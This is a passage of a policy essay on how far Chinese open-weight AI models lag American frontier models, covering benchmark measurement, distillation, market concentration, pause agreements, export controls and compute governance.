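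Average lags over time are therefore longer than lags at release. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and so does a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. All these figures would be higher if they included models that American companies have built but not released.

### Has the lag fallen since 2023?

The gap in test scores between OpenAI and some of its rivals narrowed sharply in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared the models of each period on four tests and set the best result at 100. In the first period, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, while Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, averaged 39.9. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

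The trend since then depends on who measures it. Yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, a month after V3. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen from three months to four. The lag has not moved steadily towards zero. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for that date.

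DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 each convinced many observers that the American lead was over. Tunguz (2026) compares the ratings of open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ratings stayed close for nearly a year after R1's release, until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 pulled ahead.

K3 appeared in July 2026 and beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6- to 12-month lead. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the two American models had been out for only 37 and 7 days, so if K3 had really equaled them, its lag would have been about five weeks at most. Raschka's broader measure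 puts the lag at about three months.

Moonshot also lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. It stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights partly gets around this shortage, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

### Why equal scores can hide a gap

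By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind American models in April 2026, and yaroslavvb's figure is 2.2 months. CAISI put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of CAISI's results show why the estimates differ so much:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
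| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Translating software between languages (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the public tests, so those tests barely distinguish them. The questions are also on the internet, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the centre as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, so its results call for some caution. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

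Kimi K3.1 Pro lost ground in the same way within days of its launch. In October it was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. Artificial Analysis then introduced a version that draws 60% of the score from tests with private questions or answers, and the gap grew to 12 points (46 against 58). The new version also has harder tasks, so leaked questions can't explain the whole change. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the best model, but it came first on a test of long computer tasks.

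Government testers found K3 especially weak at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

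### How much of the catching up is copying?

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends a closed model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. Distillation can start only after the leader has released the model, so a developer that relied on distillation would always be some months behind.

American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that in the two months before K3.1 Pro appeared, Anthropic complained again, OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop distillation, and three American security agencies stepped in. Chinese developers released no flagship models during those months, and sceptics concluded that they could not progress without copying. Moonshot responds that K3 improved mainly because of original changes to its architecture,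 the way the model's calculations are arranged. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences.

Both arguments are weak. A developer can invent a better architecture and still train it on answers from another developer's model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training, and Moonshot could have used answers collected before the defences improved. On the other side, two months without a flagship model is not long for companies that release only a few a year.

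The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

A better test is whether the lag grows now that copying is harder. Raschka's figures show no sign of this yet, since K3.1 Pro's lag at release was a month shorter than K3's. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

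### Measures that level off and measures that keep rising

The same two developers can appear to be converging or drifting apart, depending on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a follower whose budget never changes. Both benefit from better chips and better training methods. The paper uses these yearly growth rates:

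- Computing power per dollar: 1.36 times
- Efficiency of training methods: 2.8 times
- The leader's spending: 3 times

The follower's effective computing power therefore multiplies by 3.8 each year (1.36 × 2.8), while the leader's multiplies by 11.4. The follower's exponential growth rate is 55% of the leader's (ln 3.8 ÷ ln 11.4 = 0.55), so after eight years it reaches the level the leader reached after 4.4 years.

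To turn this into abilities, Fogelson and colleagues use METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, and the paper has the leader's figure doubling every seven months. The table applies the paper's numbers to two developers who start level with GPT-4 in March 2023:

| Years | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Ratio | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success | Gap |
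|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 8.5 | 89% | 56% | 33 points |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 73 | 99.8% | 92% | 7 points |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | 620 | over 99.9% | 99% | under 1 point |

The later rows show the direction of change and aren't meant as forecasts. The follower's success rate on one-hour tasks falls further behind the leader's for several years, then catches up because neither can exceed 100%. The ratio of their task lengths keeps growing, since task length has no upper limit.

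Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit. If a measure has no upper limit and grows smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective computing power. Suppose both developers start with C equal to 1. After t years, log C is 2.44t for the leader and 1.34t for the follower, so the gap in log C grows by 1.1 every year. The gap in log(log C) is ln(2.44t) − ln(1.34t), which is 0.6 whatever the value of t, so the gap shrinks on a measure that rises more slowly than log(log C).

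Two models can look almost equal on one measure of an ability and far apart on another. Suppose one gets 99% of the steps in a task right and the other gets 98%. If a single mistake makes the task fail, the first model has an even chance of completing 69 steps and the second only 34. A customer who needs short answers can buy the cheaper model, while one who needs a month of unsupervised work has a strong reason to pay for the better one.

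Export controls that limit a follower's computing power can only delay dangers that arise once its models are good enough, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. In the example, the leader can do 90% of one-hour tasks after 4.1 years and the follower after 7.5, so the limit on the follower's budget delays it by 3.4 years. Controls could preserve a gap for much longer where more is always better, such as in how many targets an AI can attack at once.

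A shrinking gap in scores is also poor evidence of a shrinking lag. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI disappear within months, and cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But in the table, the gap on one-hour tasks falls from 33 points to 7 between years four and eight, while the lag doubles from 1.8 years to 3.6. Abiri's conclusion may still be right, but lags measured in months support it better than gaps in scores do.

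If the follower in the example had matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and never raised its budget, it would now be about 20 months behind. The measured lags of real followers are mostly between two and ten months. Chinese developers have raised their spending, and they may also have gained more from published methods and copying. A follower that doubled its spending every year while the leader tripled its own would fall only about two months further behind each year.

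Followers can also nearly match a leader's model with much less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 from the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. This advantage would shrink if leaders could keep their best methods secret.

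### How many developers are at the frontier?

The number of developers at the frontier depends on how strictly one defines it. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models on Artificial Analysis's index, with Google next. But five developers came first on at least one of the index's nine tests. Anthropic led four, OpenAI two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot one each. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models and says the open-weight market is much more crowded.

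Akimitsu's concentration indices are easier to interpret as a number of equal firms, which is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Stage | Index | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

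AI models are the least concentrated stage, even if a full count of their use would probably give fewer than 8.7 equal firms.

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Using Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, the index for countries is at least 75² + 15², or 5,850. That is as concentrated as a market split equally among 1.7 countries.

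### Will the frontier narrow?

The usual reason for expecting fewer developers is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of frontier AI rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and conclude that most countries cannot train models at the leaders' pace. At those rates, something that costs $1 billion now would cost $32 billion to $525 billion in five years. Akimitsu cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that large developers also get more out of their computing power, data and staff.

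Revenue and users could have the same effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that only real revenue brings in more investment. A company that publishes its weights gives up some user feedback and revenue, because other firms can serve the model. In many runs of RAND's model, one country's lead even grows without limit.

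Fogelson and colleagues expect a few rich developers to dominate the uses where more ability is always valuable, and many developers to compete in the rest. This seems more plausible than a single forecast for the whole of AI.

The number of frontier developers that can survive depends on the size of the market as well as on costs. The number of firms making leading-edge logic chips fell from about 25 to three as each new process required a larger share of the market to pay for it. In AI, the market has so far grown at least as fast as costs. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' revenue more than tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the market keeps pace with costs, it can support at least as many frontier developers as it does now. Once revenue grows more slowly than costs, some developers will probably have to drop out.

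Smaller developers may reach that point first. Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, after doubling it every year since 2022, according to CAISI (2026). Doubling each year is at the bottom of the range for cost growth. Investors can cover the difference for a while. They valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, up from $7 billion when it went public in January.

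### Fewer firms can still change places

Even if only three AI developers remain, the lead may keep changing. TSMC passed Intel when only three firms were still making the most advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix passed Samsung in a memory market with three large suppliers. An industry becomes harder to enter as firms leave it, but the remaining firms may be as able to overtake one another as before, or more able, since each has more customers and money than it had in a crowded market.

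The leader in AI has changed far more often than the leader in chips did. On Epoch AI's scores, Google passed OpenAI in November 2025, lost the lead in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. These differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two companies were about level. By December Anthropic led on the Progress Index. None of these changes affected the United States' lead over China.

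Forecasters should therefore predict separately how many developers will be at the frontier, which firm and country will lead, and how long each will stay in front. Each prediction needs a date and a measure, for example the number of developers with a model less than six months behind the best one at the end of 2030.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that only three developers will remain, all of them American. If the leader has a 70% chance of keeping first place each year, it has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of keeping it for five years in a row. Today's leader would therefore probably lose its place, even though the United States would be certain to lead throughout.

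## Should a strategy assume that the lead will last?

AI strategies differ in how long a lead they need, and the record supports some of them much better than others:

| Strategy | Lead it needs | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Win a short decisive period | A few months, at the right moment | Followers are mostly 2 to 10 months behind in AI models |
| Buy time for safety work or negotiation | One to two years | Longer than the usual lag in AI models, shorter than the lag in chips |
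| Hold permanent superiority | No end date | No lead in chips has proved irreversible |

### A few months at the right moment

The United States can realistically hold a lead of a few months, but it has to use that lead before it ends. According to Graylin, the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work, and it reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, American forces need 12 months to start using a new model, and Chinese forces need two. Chinese forces would then be using the new capability ten months after American developers achieved it, two months before American forces.

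Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) expects a government that controls a model with a new military capability to deploy it much faster, within weeks. If Graylin is right about the delays, faster approval would help this strategy more than a slightly better model would.

A short lead can also bring benefits that outlast it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those repairs will still protect users after other AI developers have an equally good model.

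### A year or two to buy time

A leader could use its lead to stop for a while and make its models safer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long it could stop before a follower caught up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it gets closer. If u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops, then:

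**time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u**

For a leader that is six months ahead, the formula gives:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | u | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 months |
| 58% | 1.4 | 9 months |
| 80% | 3.9 | 12 months |
| 94% | 15.8 | 18 months |

How long a leader could stop therefore depends partly on the disputed question of how much copying takes place. A leader with a six-month lead could stop for a year or more if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, as American companies say, but for only about six months if they rely on their own ideas. Gan's main example uses 12 months, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement.

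In that example, a 12-month pause with continued safety research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 80% to 29%. These percentages come from a very pessimistic scenario and depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%.

Slowing the follower adds little to the time available. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds about a month and a half, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds about three months.

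A pause that both countries agree to could last longer, but Gan finds that it gets harder to maintain. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes work can catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to watch more closely as this time shrinks, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

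A bigger lead has mixed effects on such an agreement. An advantage in chips gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, because a follower with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. But the follower gains less from cooperating if it expects to do worse in a race. If the leader expects to win 55% of what is at stake instead of 50%, the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19.

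If the lag is three to eight months, the first three rows of the table imply that a leader acting alone could stop for between three and 16 months. A leader whose plan needs two years would have to lengthen its lead first.

### Permanent superiority

The assumption that a lead will be permanent has the least support. Samsung lost first place in DRAM after about 32 years, and even ASML's monopoly in EUV machines could face Chinese competition by around 2040. Some leads in RAND's model grow without limit, but mostly in runs that assume AI improves itself faster than followers can copy it.

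A government could also never confirm that this strategy had worked, because a lead of any length may still end. It would have to pay indefinitely to stay ahead, and if it lost the lead, a plan with no provision for that would fail badly.

### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI models by 2028. It considers computing power the most important input to AI, and says Chinese developers have made up for their shortage by distilling American models and by using American chips that they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic expects the gap to widen if governments cut off this access to chips, stop the distillation and tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

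Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would then have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It expects this advantage to compound, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. AI that does research would strengthen the effect.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, governments have acted, and China cannot match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, they have not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by putting AI to use faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

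Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict, so it would benefit commercially from these policies. Its forecast also requires the lead to grow considerably. A lead of 12 to 24 months is four to eight times Raschka's latest figure of 93 days, and 1.5 to 3 times the eight months that CAISI found in April.

Slower growth in Chinese spending would probably not be enough. If Chinese spending doubled each year while American spending tripled, the lag would grow by only about two months a year, reaching about seven months on Raschka's measure and a year on CAISI's by the end of 2028. Anthropic's plan could widen the lag more because it would also take away computing power that Chinese developers already use. But American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and the lag has not clearly grown since.

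Although Anthropic uses the phrase "lock in", it describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. It therefore mainly forecasts a durable lead, though its argument about compounding would point to an irreversible one if the effect were strong enough.

### Giving up safety rules for speed

Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it were well ahead.

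Abiri criticises a different argument based on the race, that extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety that rules provide. The article calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead. Its supporters expect one because rivals cannot afford the data centres, export controls keep the best chips from them, and customers find it costly to switch to another company's AI.

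Abiri answers that AI methods get cheaper and spread quickly. The price of using a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, many developers publish their models, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic blames the short lag mainly on smuggling, rented chips and distillation, all of which governments could restrict. But even with those restrictions, cheaper methods and researchers changing jobs would still help followers.

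Abiri concedes that even a one-year lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a country could do with a one-year lead, which the history of chips cannot settle.

Abiri also doubts that safety rules cause much delay. Britain's financial regulator, for example, cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40% when it let them test new products under supervision. China has binding rules too, and a security review reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This is good evidence that Chinese developers are regulated, but it weakens the claim that rules cause little delay, since six months could use up the whole American lead.

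Whether a rule reduces the risk also depends on its design. In Gan's example, the follower races no matter what the leader does, and the risk of catastrophe is 80% if the leader races too. A rule that makes the leader devote 25% of its computing power to safety and only 5% to building stronger models cuts the risk from 80% to 41%. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk instead raises the risk of catastrophe to 97%, because it slows the leader just when models are most dangerous and lets the follower catch up.

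The two positions are compatible, since a government could restrict chip exports and keep its safety rules. It may need both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another even if the nearest Chinese model were two years behind, so each would have a reason to release models early. A national lead gives them time to be careful only if they all slow down together, which would probably require regulation.

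### What export controls gain and cost

Supporters of export controls mostly promise to delay China's progress. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) says that controls raise China's costs and give the United States time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that the controls did not stop DeepSeek's cheap, capable model or Huawei's advanced phone of 2023. Both views fit the evidence from SMIC and Huawei, whose processors kept improving but fell further behind.

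Controls also give the follower a reason to build its own industry. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect after a 2007 American rule restricted exports that could help China's military. The rule's first draft covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

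Imports of the restricted goods fell by 55%, so other countries did not make up for the lost American supplies. But the affected firms raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

This is strong evidence that controls make firms try harder, but weaker evidence that they help the follower catch up. Patents don't show whether a new product works as well as the import it replaces. The 2007 rule also covered many kinds of goods, most of them probably easier to replace than an EUV machine. As Anthropic points out, China was already spending heavily on chips before the recent controls.

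Whether delaying Chinese chipmakers is worth giving them more incentive to catch up depends on when the delay matters. Suppose controls set them back three years, but their extra effort then makes them advance 25% faster than they would have without controls. They recover the lost ground after 12 years (3 ÷ 0.25), or after six if they advance 50% faster. After that, the controls have left the leader worse off. An issue brief by ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, argues that controls help if AI transforms the economy and warfare within two or three years, but may backfire if that takes long enough for China to develop its own chips.

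Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China some American chips so that it has less reason to replace them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues that supports a middle course. In the model, very strict controls backfire because the rival innovates faster, while lax controls fail because the rival evades them. The model gives no simple test of when real controls have become too strict. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect evasion through smuggling and rented chips in the short term, and a supply chain without American companies later.

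The leader also loses sales when it restricts exports. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that export controls caused a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the affected American suppliers lost market value, revenue, profits, bank credit and jobs. Their capital spending stayed stable, so the controls had not yet weakened their ability to expand. The lost revenue matters little while AI chips are scarce and other customers will buy them. It could matter much more in a slump, because that is when Samsung gained on rivals that had to cut investment.

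Finally, American controls need allies' cooperation. If Dutch or Japanese firms can supply what American firms are barred from selling, the controls do little harm to China and take customers away from the American firms. Suppose a control depends on three other governments, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its part in place each year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do so for five years is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Graylin warns that controls are already alienating chip companies in allied countries, whose markets are shrinking.

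### Governing AI through chips

Governments could also use the concentrated chip supply to enforce safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Only countries that met its standards for regulating advanced AI could import the best chips. Chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

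But the proposal works only while the supply stays concentrated. Belfield puts Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away", yet says building the institutions may also take years or decades.

According to Ansari, verifying a treaty would be much easier if each AI chip contained a secure meter that counted its calculations. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meter, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started at the beginning of 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects the opportunity to end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, so even the fastest schedule would miss the earlier date.

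Both end dates are rough judgements. The later date seems reasonable for chip production, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China will make 7 nm chips in volume with its own machines between 2032 and 2038. But the opportunity could end sooner if developers learn to train leading models on many small, scattered groups of chips, which are harder to find than a large data centre. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion internal numbers this way, though these are far smaller than the leading models.

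Some methods don't need new chips. Inspectors can visit data centres and check their power use, and cloud companies already keep records of how many chips each customer uses. Software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide what they are doing.

Strict export controls could undermine this kind of governance. China has a reason to accept inspections if it gets advanced chips in return, but much less reason if it expects never to get them or can make its own. Graylin similarly argues that the United States loses leverage in negotiations generally as China depends on it less.

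### A policy that needs five years

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the assumption of a lasting lead can matter. Suppose a policy costs 40 units and brings a benefit of 100 if the lead lasts five years, but no benefit if it ends sooner. A government could pay the whole cost at the start, or pay 8 at the beginning of each year and stop if the lead ends. It could instead choose a policy that costs 10 and brings a benefit of 30 whether or not the lead lasts.

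The table gives the average gain or loss for three different chances of keeping the lead in any one year:

| Chance of keeping the lead each year | Chance that it lasts five years | Pay 40 at the start | Pay 8 a year, stop if the lead ends | Policy that works either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | −32 | −11 | +20 |
| 80% | 33% | −7 | +6 | +20 |
| 95% | 77% | +37 | +41 | +20 |

If the lead has an 80% chance of surviving each year, for example, it lasts five years with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The expected benefit is then 33, which is 7 less than the cost of 40. Paying yearly reduces the expected cost to about 27, which makes the same policy worthwhile.

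Paying everything at the start beats the policy that works either way only if the lead has more than a 60% chance of lasting five years, or about 90% in each year. ASML's lead in EUV machines probably meets that standard, but no AI company's lead in models comes close. If a five-year lead brought a benefit of 1,000 instead of 100, paying at the start would be better even if the lead had only a 60% chance of lasting each year. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage can therefore accept a lower chance that the lead will last, but has to defend their estimate of the benefit as well as of that chance.

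Several real choices resemble the policy that works whether or not the lead lasts. Safety research is useful to whoever leads, and it can also help an agreement last. In Gan's example, an agreement lasts about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries commit to the same safety research. Cheaper monitoring can also help an agreement last. Repairing software flaws protects users even after rivals have equally good models, and better security at AI companies keeps their models from criminals as well as from foreign competitors.

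A government that repeals safety rules to gain speed may not be able to restore them before they are needed. Export controls can be easier to adjust if governments review them regularly and relax those that no longer delay the follower. The MATCH Act would expire after five years, but an annual review would allow governments to identify a failing control much sooner. Even then, relaxing a control would not undo the investment it had already encouraged in China.
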